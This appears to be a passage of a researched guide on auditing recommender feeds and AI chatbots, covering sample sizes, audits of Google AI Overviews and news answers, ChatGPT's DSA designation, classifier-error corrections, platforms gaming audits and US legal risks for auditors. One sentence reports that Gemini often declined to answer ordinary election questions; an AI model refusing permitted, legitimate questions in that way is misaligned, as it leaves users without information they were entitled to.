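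The table shows how many answers the auditor needs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level.

| True error rates | Answers per group |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | about 80 |
| 20% and 30% | about 290 |
| 20% and 25% | about 1,090 |

These numbers hold only if every answer is independent. If all 290 come from one account per group, the auditor has learned only that these two accounts differ, perhaps because of some other detail in their memories. Each group therefore needs many accounts.

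The audit also needs many questions. Asking ten questions 29 times each gives 290 answers, which is enough for a conclusion about those ten questions. But suppose the gap between the groups varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average gap over ten questions then has a standard error of about 6 points as an estimate for voting questions in general, however often the auditor repeats them. With 40 questions, the standard error falls to about 3 points.

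The repeat counts in the literature are much lower because they serve a different purpose. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* reviews work by Schulte and colleagues, who suggest starting with seven or eight runs per question, based on a small set of Swiss queries. *Ask Again* (2026) points out that such advice concerns whether a brand or source appears, not the order of items within an answer. It uses 50 runs per test on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to check whether the suggested number is also enough to measure order. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* itself advises continuing until the estimate is precise enough for the decision at hand. That is sensible if the auditor sets the required precision in advance, because stopping as soon as a difference looks significant produces many false positives.

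### What audits found in Google's AI Overviews

In one large audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries from Google's public lists between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They searched from Virginia, with a fresh browser profile each time. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. It appeared much less often for politically sensitive topics. Almost 30% of the websites that the overviews cited were missing from the first page of ordinary results.

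The researchers split the answers into 98,020 claims and checked each against the cited pages. The pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims and didn't address another 7.0%. The 7.0% figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers could check claims only against the page text that the software could retrieve.

Agnoli and colleagues got much worse results for health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026. They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set with a separate physician-written marking scheme for each question. An AI Overview appeared for 96.4% of them. After the correction for HallOumi's errors, the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, which none of the cited pages advised. Citations were missing from 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions,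 compared with 6.4% of those on low-risk questions.

GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews using the physicians' schemes. The overviews earned 54.2% of the points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Where a scheme listed a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. Accuracy was unrelated to how well an overview's sources supported its statements, so an auditor who checks only citations learns little about whether the advice is right.

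The low score for completeness is partly due to the questions, which averaged 44 words. Some came from longer conversations with a chatbot, and most people don't search that way. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than physicians agreed with each other, but the physicians often disagreed.

The two audits reached different conclusions about the quality of the sources, but they could both be right because they measured different things. Xu and colleagues scored the general reliability of websites across all topics and found the cited websites more credible than the ordinary results. Agnoli and colleagues looked for features of individual health pages, such as a named author with credentials, and found the cited sources worse on four of six criteria, with more commercial health sites and fewer academic and government ones.

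*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) used a test that doesn't require the auditor to know the right answer. For 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care, the researchers compared the AI Overview with the featured snippet, a passage that Google quotes from a web page near the top of the results. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases.

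Auditors seem to have studied AI Mode much less. AI Mode wasn't yet available outside the United States when the public broadcasters studied news answers in 2025.

### News and elections

That study, the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), is one of the largest tests of how chatbots handle news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is an alliance of public broadcasters, and 22 broadcasters from 18 countries took part. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 common questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", in 14 languages. They started a new chat for each question and asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

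They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The table gives the share of each assistant's answers that had significant problems. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Assistant | Any | Factual accuracy | Sourcing | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% |
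| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% |

Gemini came last overall because of its sourcing but had the fewest serious factual errors, a difference that a single score for each assistant would not have shown.

The share of the BBC's own answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Part of the drop may come from easier questions, since the larger project had to choose them further ahead and so included fewer fast-moving stories. The broadcasters also have a stake in the result, because assistants use their work and may take their audience. Hiding the assistants' names keeps that stake from skewing the comparison between assistants, but doesn't protect the overall scores. The scores describe products from mid-2025, when ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI had replaced that model by the time the report came out that October.

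Tests of chatbots on elections go back to 2023, when the non-profits AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about votes in Switzerland, Bavaria and Hesse and found factual errors in about a third of the answers. *How Generative AI Chatbots Responded to Questions and Fact-checks* (Simon, Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024) put 100 questions to three chatbots before the British election of July 2024. ChatGPT and Perplexity usually answered, while Gemini often declined. The study collected only one answer per question from each chatbot, so it couldn't show how much a chatbot's answers to the same question varied.

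For its October 2026 report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It graded by hand the repeated answers to 22 of these questions, including some on voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods on the sensitive civic topics. But some presented outdated rules as current, and several gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, so a voter who asks once could easily get a bad answer.

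Chatbots may still do better than the search results they replace. The American broadcaster NPR and the rating company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

A chatbot that is right 99% of the time will answer a question correctly ten times in a row only about 90% of the time. Google DeepMind's benchmark Humanity's First Exam now tests this consistency by measuring how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best score in December 2026 was 92.4%, by a competitor's model.

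### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA, the first chatbot to receive that status. ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which responds to prompts and can search the web to do so. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties.

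The DSA's risk assessments, commissioned audits and access for vetted researchers will then apply to ChatGPT too, and other researchers will have a right to data publicly accessible on its interface. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that OpenAI must publish an archive of its advertisements. This requirement comes weeks after OpenAI announced that it would bring advertisements to ChatGPT across Europe. The Commission can also investigate the service itself and "any related system".

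It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. If someone asks about a vaccine and ChatGPT answers without searching the web, OpenAI could argue that the answer isn't a search result. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering only the part that retrieves information. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate the search and chat functions, and they see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

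The legal scholar Tobias Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the designation defensible because the DSA lets search engines present results in any format. Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to follow once they have enough users. But lawmakers wrote the DSA with services that spread other people's content in mind, and some of its rules fit chatbots badly because chatbots also write their own. The Commission had not yet published the decision itself when Mast commented on 2 September.

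AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which the overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, but only Google can see which news sites lose clicks across all its users. Researchers could make a similar request to OpenAI for data on how often ChatGPT searches the web before answering real users' questions about an election. Auditors can't learn this by repeating questions from test accounts.

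## How far can an audit's findings be trusted?

Most audits run once, on one platform, for a few weeks. Auditors usually report how much the results varied during those weeks, but that doesn't show whether the findings still hold a year later or apply beyond the test accounts.

### Repeating an audit

In early 2025, Matej Mosnar and colleagues at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Bratislava repeated two audits of TikTok's "For You" feed, one published in 2022 by Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman, the other in 2024 by Karan Vombatkere and colleagues. According to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, the work took about nine person-months. The published code for the 2022 audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the code for the 2024 audit didn't work. The original papers also left out details such as how long accounts watched some of the videos. Some of the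 older tests were poorly designed, with accounts watching the videos they were supposed to be interested in for less time than the others, which would have suggested to TikTok that they weren't interested.

TikTok had changed too. About one item in four was now an advertisement and one in 20 a livestream. It also altered the code of its web pages several times while the team was working. The 2022 audit had trained accounts on a sports event of the time, which few people would still be posting about. TikTok banned five of the new accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the team couldn't run the audit there.

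Both older audits had found that following a creator affected later recommendations most, whereas Mosnar's team found that watching videos did. The team also found that the feeds of two identical accounts were only 10% similar, compared with 35% in the 2022 audit. But in its location test, the feeds of American control accounts were 25% to 38% similar, so it isn't clear how much the similarity changed. About 36% of videos matched an account's interests, however, which is consistent with the earlier range of 30% to 50%.

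The evidence that TikTok had changed its algorithm is weak. Each test used one or two pairs of accounts, and watching made a test account's feed only about two percentage points less similar to its control's, which could easily be noise.

Another possible explanation is that the recommender never received the likes and follows that the team was testing. When the team asked TikTok for the accounts' data under the GDPR, the files listed almost every video watched but, for most accounts, none of the likes and follows. The same happened with ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while likes made in the phone app appeared as expected. Any auditor who works through a website can make the same check with very little effort.

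The choice of measure also affected the findings. When the team compared all the hashtags on two videos, feeds from most other countries were about a tenth as similar to American feeds as American feeds were to each other. When they counted two videos as similar if they shared at least one hashtag, similarity was about 65% between those countries' feeds and American feeds, and 80% to 90% among American feeds. Location looks decisive on the first measure and moderately important on the second. Auditors can guard against this by choosing the measure before they collect data and reporting at least one alternative.

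Publishing the code makes an audit repeatable. If the list of recommended videos is published too, later researchers can work out whether the algorithm changed or only the supply of videos. Running the same accounts every month would be better still, because a single repeat after three years can't show when a change happened.

### Why audits of polarising topics disagree

Audits of whether feeds push people towards extremes have produced contradictory results, on YouTube and elsewhere. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026), also from the Kempelen Institute, lists studies in which recommenders led accounts to more partisan videos and others in which they led accounts to harmless entertainment. Most of these studies covered only politics, so the team ran the same test on several topics.

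The audit used 68 accounts that appeared to be in the United States. In the main test, each of 32 accounts searched for and watched 25 videos that took one side on the flat earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. Each account then scrolled through its feed for about an hour a day over 15 days in September 2025. GPT-4.1 classified each video from its description and a transcript. If the video matched the account's side, or was about cooking, the account watched it in full, liked it and bookmarked it.

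The eight accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 political videos. The eight interested in the flat earth theory received 735 videos about it, those interested in vaccines received 126 on that topic, and those interested in climate change received six. Cooking videos came to dominate the feeds of all but the political accounts.

The cooking accounts liked every cooking video they saw, and TikTok predictably showed them more. The political accounts did the same with political videos, and politics made up about 60% to 80% of their feeds. The difference between topics is more interesting. TikTok may be holding back topics that attract misinformation. Pecher and colleagues point out that popular vaccine hashtags have been used about as often as political ones, so popularity alone doesn't explain the gap. This is only partial evidence, because a hashtag's total use is a poor measure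 of how many new videos were posted that month.

In January 2026 the team ran four more accounts, which watched videos for and against Donald Trump equally. Among the videos in their feeds that took a side, the share critical of Trump rose from about 85% to about 90%. This is the reverse of the Republican skew that Ibrahim and colleagues had found during the 2024 campaign. The two results could both be right if TikTok's users or its algorithm favour attacks on whoever is in power. Most of the skew in the 2024 audit came from videos attacking the Democrats, who held the presidency at the time, and by 2026 Trump was president. Four accounts are far too few to test this idea, but the two audits together are a good reason to give a date with any claim that TikTok favours one party.

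### What the platform knows from elsewhere

Unlike a real person, a new test account usually has no browsing history outside the platform. Google's privacy policy allows the company to use what it learns on other websites to personalise its services. Many news sites contain Google software, such as its visitor statistics tool or embedded YouTube videos, that can send Google information about who visits. An audit that varies only what accounts watch on YouTube would miss any effect of this tracking.

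*Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (Chouaki, Nazir and Siby, 2026) tests whether tracking on other websites affects YouTube's recommendations. Each sock puppet starts with an empty browser and watches one sports video, because YouTube's homepage otherwise shows no recommendations. It then reads 20 news articles a day for five days and returns to YouTube after each day's reading. Four groups read articles from the extreme left, left, right or extreme right, a fifth reads articles that fact-checkers have marked as false, and a control group reads nothing. The experiment runs in both Chrome, which allows tracking by default, and Brave, which blocks most of it. If recommendations change only in Chrome, tracking is the likely cause.

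The paper mostly describes a design and reports one early result. Using 100 sock puppets, the researchers compared the recommended videos with a list of false claims. They used cosine similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and has a maximum of 1. After the reading, the average similarity rose by 0.0134 in Chrome and didn't rise in Brave. This fits the hypothesis, but the increase is tiny and the researchers give no margin of error. A video that debunks a false claim would also score as similar to it. The researchers have not yet measured any effect on the political slant of recommendations, and none of the sock puppets was logged in, although Google can follow logged-in users most easily.

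Nobody yet knows how much this gap matters. Auditors can reduce it by giving sock puppets a browsing history on other sites, and estimate it by running the same test from real people's accounts, as Hannák's team did with Google searches.

### Errors in labelling

Suppose an account sees 1,000 videos, 50 of them harmful, and a classifier correctly labels 90% of the harmful videos and 90% of the harmless ones. It flags 45 of the 50 harmful videos and 95 of the 950 harmless ones, so only 45 of the 140 flagged videos, or 32%, are harmful. An auditor who reports the flagged share would say that 14% of the feed is harmful, when the true figure is 5%.

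Classifier errors also distort comparisons between feeds. If a second feed is 10% harmful, the same classifier flags 18% of it. The second feed contains twice as much harmful content as the first but appears to contain only 29% more. The distortion is worse if the classifier makes different mistakes on different feeds. Suppose both feeds are 5% harmful, but one contains more sarcasm and the classifier wrongly flags 15% of its harmless videos instead of 10%. The classifier then flags about 19% of that feed and 14% of the other, and the auditor reports a bias that doesn't exist.

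If the error rates are known, the auditor can correct the total. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, review the standard formula, which dates from 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the proportion of harmful videos that the classifier flags, and specificity is the proportion of harmless videos that it does not flag. In the example both are 0.9, so the formula gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.8 = 5%. This is the correct share of harmful videos, but the formula can't identify which of the 140 flagged videos are harmful.

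The auditor has to estimate both rates from videos that people have labelled, and small errors in these estimates can greatly change the corrected share. With 100 hand-labelled harmless videos, the estimate of a 90% specificity has a standard error of three points. An estimate of 87% gives a corrected share of 1.3%, while an estimate of 93% gives 8.4%. With 1,000 such videos, estimates one standard error either side of 90% give a range of about 3.9% to 6.1%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable for weak classifiers, because its denominator gets close to zero.

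In a simpler method, the auditor has people label a random sample of the feed, measures how far the classifier's share exceeds theirs in that sample, and subtracts the difference from the classifier's figure for the whole feed. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that this is more precise than the older formula when samples are large.

For either method, the hand-labelled items must resemble the feed. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about tests of AI systems. In its example, the corrected difference between two conditions could have been anywhere from −15 to +20 percentage points, so it was unclear which condition had the higher rate. Pecher's team tested GPT-4.1 on 350 hand-picked videos. The model identified the topic correctly in 95% of the vaccine tests, and its mistakes were false alarms. At that rate it should have wrongly flagged hundreds of videos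 in the vaccine accounts' feeds, yet it flagged only 126 in total. Its error rate in the feeds was evidently lower than in the test, but the researchers don't know what it was.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, corrected the estimated share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%. For educational posts, the corrected figure was 12.7% using one person's labels and 24.0% using another's. When labels lead to such different results, it seems more honest to report both figures.

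Language models have made labelling cheap enough for auditors to classify every video they collect, but errors in the labels can lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models they tried led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and small models about half the time. Usually the error was to miss a real effect rather than to find one that didn't exist. Errors were most common when a result was close to the threshold for statistical significance, as many differences between feeds are.

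These models are well behind the current ones, which presumably make fewer mistakes. But better models may not solve another problem the study found. Where there was no real effect, a researcher who tried several models and a handful of wordings for the instructions could still find a "significant" one in 94% of cases. Auditors can rule this out by fixing the model and the instructions before they see the data. Human labels also reduce false positives. In the study, 100 of them alone gave fewer than large numbers of uncorrected model labels, although an auditor with so few labels will miss many real effects.

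### From a few accounts to all users

Auditors can show with a handful of accounts that a platform did something. If TikTok has promised not to recommend some kind of video to teenagers, and 20 of an auditor's 30 teenage accounts receive it, the promise is broken, wherever those accounts were and whatever happened to everyone else. But 20 out of 30 is not an estimate of how many real teenagers see such videos. For that the accounts would have to behave like a representative sample of teenagers, and no sock puppet audit has come close. (Volunteers who donate data are real people, but not typical ones.)

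A finding of no mistreatment is even harder to generalise. Morosini's team used 14 personas on X. Suppose an auditor picked 14 types of user at random and found that the platform treated none of them badly. The platform could still be mistreating up to 19% of all types, because at that rate a random sample of 14 would include no mistreated type about 5% of the time. Adding more accounts per type wouldn't lower the 19%. Auditors also rarely choose types at random, so even that figure is optimistic.

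An audit's findings also depend on how long it runs. In Pecher's political accounts, the share of videos matching the accounts' interests fell to about 20% around the end of the third and sixth days, as TikTok tried out other topics. Cooking videos began to dominate the flat earth feeds only after five days. Ending the audit on the third day would have produced quite different findings for both sets of feeds.

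Findings also don't carry over from one platform to another. In a University of Padua thesis, *Comparing Algorithmic Curation Across Social Media Platforms Using Sock Puppet Agents*, Caki (2026) ran the same left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral personas on X, Bluesky and Truth Social from December 2025 to May 2026. For accounts that had shown no interests, 20.7% of posts were political on X, 35.5% on Bluesky and 78.5% on Truth Social. Truth Social's feed leaned right for every persona. Bluesky's leaned left and hardly responded to the persona, while on X a left-leaning persona changed its feed a lot. Auditing only X would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from auditing only Bluesky about how much behaviour matters.

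The best remedy is to decide in advance which users the audit is about, then spend the budget on more kinds of user, more places and more weeks rather than on more copies of the same account. Donated data can help by showing how people in each group really behave and how common each behaviour is.

### When the platform recognises the auditor

Auditors assume that the platform treats them like any other user. It may not, and it can skew the results without lying. Meta changed Facebook's ranking during the 2020 election study for its own reasons, and TikTok bans test accounts under its general rules against bots. But a company that knows which searches an auditor will run can also improve only those results.

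Meta appears to have done something like this in Japan, according to a Reuters report based on internal Meta documents and carried by the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2025). Japanese regulators were using Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of its advertisements, to check how many scam advertisements the company was running. Meta staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for regulators, investigators and journalists. Within a few months, staff were finding fewer than 100 scam advertisements a week, and none on the last four days. Meta then used the tactic in other countries. Its spokesperson replied that this was not misleading, because the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms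 as well as from the library. That is a fair point about the deleted advertisements, but regulators could no longer use their searches to learn about the ones that remained.

Computer scientists have studied how an auditor could prevent this kind of manipulation. They usually consider a simple case, in which a system answers yes or no and the auditor checks whether two groups get a yes equally often. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a platform can cheat. If the auditor asks about 200 people from each group, one changed answer moves a group's rate by half a percentage point, so the platform can hide a one-point gap by changing two answers out of 400. If the auditor knows the true answers to five of the 400 questions, it has about a 2.5% chance of catching the platform.

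Theorists call an audit manipulation-proof if any other system that would have given the same answers as the platform must have almost the same gap between the groups. But *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) points out that this guarantee assumes the platform never changes an answer it has already given. Feeds don't meet this assumption, because even an honest platform shows the same account different posts a minute later. The guarantee also requires the auditor to know what general type of model the platform uses.

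*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a case closer to an auditor's real situation, in which the auditor has some idea of what honest answers would look like, for instance from a set of posts that people have already judged. The paper proves that if the platform knows what the auditor knows, it can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. If the auditor keeps the reference data secret, the platform can still hide some unfairness, but the more it hides, the more likely it is to be caught. An auditor who publishes everything so that others can repeat the audit therefore makes the next audit easier to cheat. A sensible compromise is to publish the code and the old questions and keep the new questions secret.

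Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues propose hiding from the platform which of its answers the auditor checks. The platform answers many more questions than the auditor will check, and encryption lets the auditor read a random subset of the answers in secret. A platform that wants to be sure of passing then has to falsify many more answers. In simulations, the auditor's chance of catching a cheating platform often roughly doubled. When one group made up only 8% of the data, however, the chance stayed very small even if the auditor knew 50 true answers. Small minorities, whom auditors often worry about most, are therefore the hardest to protect. The method also needs a regulator who can force the platform to take part, and nobody has adapted it to a live feed.

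Combining sources is more practical for most outsiders. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies only on a channel the platform controls can't detect manipulation if the platform answers consistently and fairly there but treats its users differently. A second source makes detection possible even if it is inaccurate, as long as the auditor knows how inaccurate it is. In one simulation, the auditor compared 127 out of 750 answers with what users saw and caught the manipulation 70% of the time, although the method for matching the two sources was wrong in about 6% of cases. The error estimate must not come from the platform, which could otherwise pass off its manipulation as noise.

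Sock puppets, plugins and official data channels have different weaknesses, so a platform has to do more work to deceive an auditor who uses all three. Suppose TikTok recognised an auditor's sock puppets and showed them fewer harmful videos, while volunteers still saw the usual number. The auditor couldn't accuse TikTok based on that difference alone, because sock puppets and volunteers behave differently and would see different videos anyway. The auditor would first need to have some sock puppets repeat the volunteers' viewing, as Hosseinmardi's bots did on YouTube, and measure the gap that remains. To close that gap, TikTok would have to show its real users fewer harmful videos too.

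## How do platforms keep auditors out, and what does the law allow?

Platforms control the accounts that sock puppets need and whether plugins can read their pages. A company that doesn't want an audit can change its software, close the auditor's accounts or threaten to sue over its terms of service. Since late 2025, some auditors in the United States have also had to worry about deportation.

### Technical barriers

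Until 2023, the easiest way to study a platform was often through its API. Twitter let approved academics download up to ten million tweets a month for free. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced the end of free access. Its large-scale packages then started at about $42,000 a month. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) describes a growing mismatch between the demand for independent evidence and researchers' means of producing it in this "post-API" environment.

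Neither tool showed what appeared in a particular person's feed, so auditors of rankings lost less than other researchers. But they lost an easy way to check whether a feed contains little news simply because people post little of it.

Auditors who collect data from a platform's pages face different obstacles. Platforms ask new accounts for a phone number, set puzzles that are hard for programs to solve, and ban accounts that behave too regularly. TikTok has banned accounts used by several teams that audited it. Platforms also change the code of their pages. In January 2019, the American newsroom ProPublica reported that Facebook had altered its pages so that ProPublica's plugin could no longer recognise political advertisements in volunteers' feeds. Facebook replied that it was protecting people's information from plugins. Ad blockers and audit plugins both detect advertisements by the "Sponsored"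 label, so a platform that fights ad blockers will also break audit plugins, even if it doesn't intend to. Plugins don't work in phone apps.

X added another barrier on 30 June 2023, when it stopped showing posts to visitors who weren't logged in. Musk blamed companies scraping the site to train AI models. X later reopened some pages. Login walls also increase auditors' legal risk, because US courts have been much more lenient toward people who scrape public pages than toward people who scrape behind a login, and anyone who opens an account has to accept the platform's terms.

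Those terms usually ban both automated data collection without permission and accounts with a false identity. A sock puppet audit breaks both rules. X's terms of November 2024 also set a price of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views in a day in breach of the rules. That clause is aimed at bulk scrapers, since Morosini's 1,120 accounts on X logged only about 200,000 exposures in more than three weeks. (X has since promised to stop banning scraping by eligible researchers.)

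### Two plugins that Facebook opposed

In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) released Ad Observer, a plugin that copied the ads volunteers saw on Facebook, along with Facebook's explanation of why each person had seen them. The results went into a public database, the Ad Observatory. Facebook's own archive of political ads left out most of the targeting information and relied heavily on advertisers to declare which ads were political.

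Facebook told the researchers in October 2020 to shut down the plugin. They refused, and in August 2021 the company disabled their personal accounts, which also cut them off from CrowdTangle and the advertisement archive's API. Facebook argued that the plugin scraped data in breach of the company's terms and collected information about people who had never installed it. It also said it had offered researchers a safer alternative, a set of targeting data from the 2020 election campaign, and was acting in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

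The researchers answered that the people who hadn't consented were advertisers, whose names already appear on their advertisements. Mozilla had reviewed the plugin's code and found that it didn't collect personal posts or information about friends. Facebook's alternative covered only three months and left out advertisements that had appeared fewer than 100 times. The day after the suspension, Facebook conceded that the FTC order hadn't required it to disable the accounts, but maintained that the order required privacy rules of the kind the researchers had broken. A day later, a senior FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

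AlgorithmWatch gave in sooner. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers used its plugin to record their Instagram feeds, and the first results suggested that Instagram favoured photographs of people wearing little clothing. Facebook, which owns Instagram, called the study flawed. At a meeting in May 2021, it told AlgorithmWatch that the plugin breached its terms and also EU data protection law, because feeds contain other people's posts. Facebook said it would move to a "more formal engagement" if the two sides couldn't resolve the matter, which AlgorithmWatch took as a threat to sue. AlgorithmWatch said its server deleted other people's data on arrival, but it ended the project in July because it couldn't risk a lawsuit against a company of that size. Facebook denied threatening to sue and said it had wanted the research to continue within its rules.

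Neither dispute reached a court, so no judge has decided whether volunteers may let an auditor's plugin copy their own feeds. In 2022, the NYU case led researchers to found the Coalition for Independent Technology Research (CITR), which now has about 500 members in 47 countries.

### When US law treats an audit as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed the access one has. Companies can also sue under it if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. For decades, it was unclear whether breaking a website's terms made access unauthorised. If it did, opening a sock puppet account could be a federal crime.

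Christian Sandvig, who led the 2014 paper that proposed platform audits, and other researchers challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in court in 2016. They wanted to test websites for discrimination, in some cases with made-up job seekers, and feared prosecution for breaking the sites' terms. In March 2020, in Sandvig v. Barr, a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a consumer website's terms is not by itself a crime under the CFAA. The judge dismissed the case as moot because the law did not prohibit the planned research.

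Researchers sometimes read more into the case than the court decided. Morosini and colleagues cite it as a 2018 decision that "allowed researchers to violate platforms' terms of service" for research, but the 2018 ruling only let part of the lawsuit continue. The 2020 ruling interpreted a criminal statute, doesn't bind other courts, and did not decide whether the First Amendment protects such research. No platform was a party, and the judge did not bar platforms from suing researchers for breach of contract or banning their accounts. Morosini's team also sensibly had a law clinic check its plans.

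The Supreme Court narrowed the law for everyone in June 2021. In Van Buren v. United States, a police officer had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for police work. The court held that he had not exceeded his access, because the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who use permitted access for a bad purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open in a footnote whether only a technical barrier can close the gate or whether a contract can too.

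The leading case on scraping public web pages is hiQ v. LinkedIn. The company hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were about to quit. In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that scraping pages open to everyone probably doesn't violate the CFAA. But in November 2022, the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors use fake accounts. The following month, hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

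But a contract can only bind someone who has agreed to it. In January 2024, a judge ruled against Meta in its lawsuit against the data company Bright Data, because Meta's terms didn't prohibit scraping public pages while logged out.

With plugins, it is harder to say whether a user can authorise access that the platform forbids. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit ruled against Power Ventures, a company that accessed Facebook through users' accounts with their permission and continued after Facebook told it to stop. An audit plugin is less intrusive, because it only copies a page that Facebook has already sent to the user's computer. The law may also be changing. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against AI agents made by the company Perplexity. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, says the ruling limits the reach of federal and state computer crime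 law.

For the methods auditors use, this leaves roughly the following position in the United States:

| What the auditor does | Under the CFAA | Under contract law |
|---|---|---|
| Scrapes public pages while logged out | Probably legal | Weak claim if the auditor never accepted the terms |
| Opens sock puppet accounts | Probably not a crime | Breaks most platforms' terms |
| Has volunteers install a plugin | Untested, and riskier after a warning letter | Possible breach, also untested |
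| Gets past a password or borrows a login | Serious risk | Breaks most platforms' terms |

The Justice Department has further lowered the criminal risk. Under its May 2022 charging policy, prosecutors shouldn't charge someone solely for violating a site's terms, for example by creating fictional accounts on hiring or housing websites. But the policy isn't law, and a later administration can withdraw it.

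### X against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Contract claims are now the main legal danger for auditors, and the most important test of them is still undecided. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, published several critical reports about Twitter. One accused the company of leaving up racist, homophobic and antisemitic posts by paying subscribers, according to MediaPost's *Hate Speech Researchers Fight Musk Bid To Revive Suit*. The company, now called X, sued that July. It alleged that CCDH had scraped the platform in breach of its terms and had used another organisation's login to get data from a commercial monitoring service. X said the reports had driven away advertisers and cost it millions of dollars.

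Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024. Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* quotes him as saying the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X was seeking compensation for advertisers' reaction to what CCDH had published, not for harm from the scraping. Breyer reasoned that to recover that kind of loss, X would have had to sue for defamation and prove that the reports were false and that CCDH knew this or recklessly ignored it. The hacking claim failed because X did not describe technological losses, such as damage to its computers.

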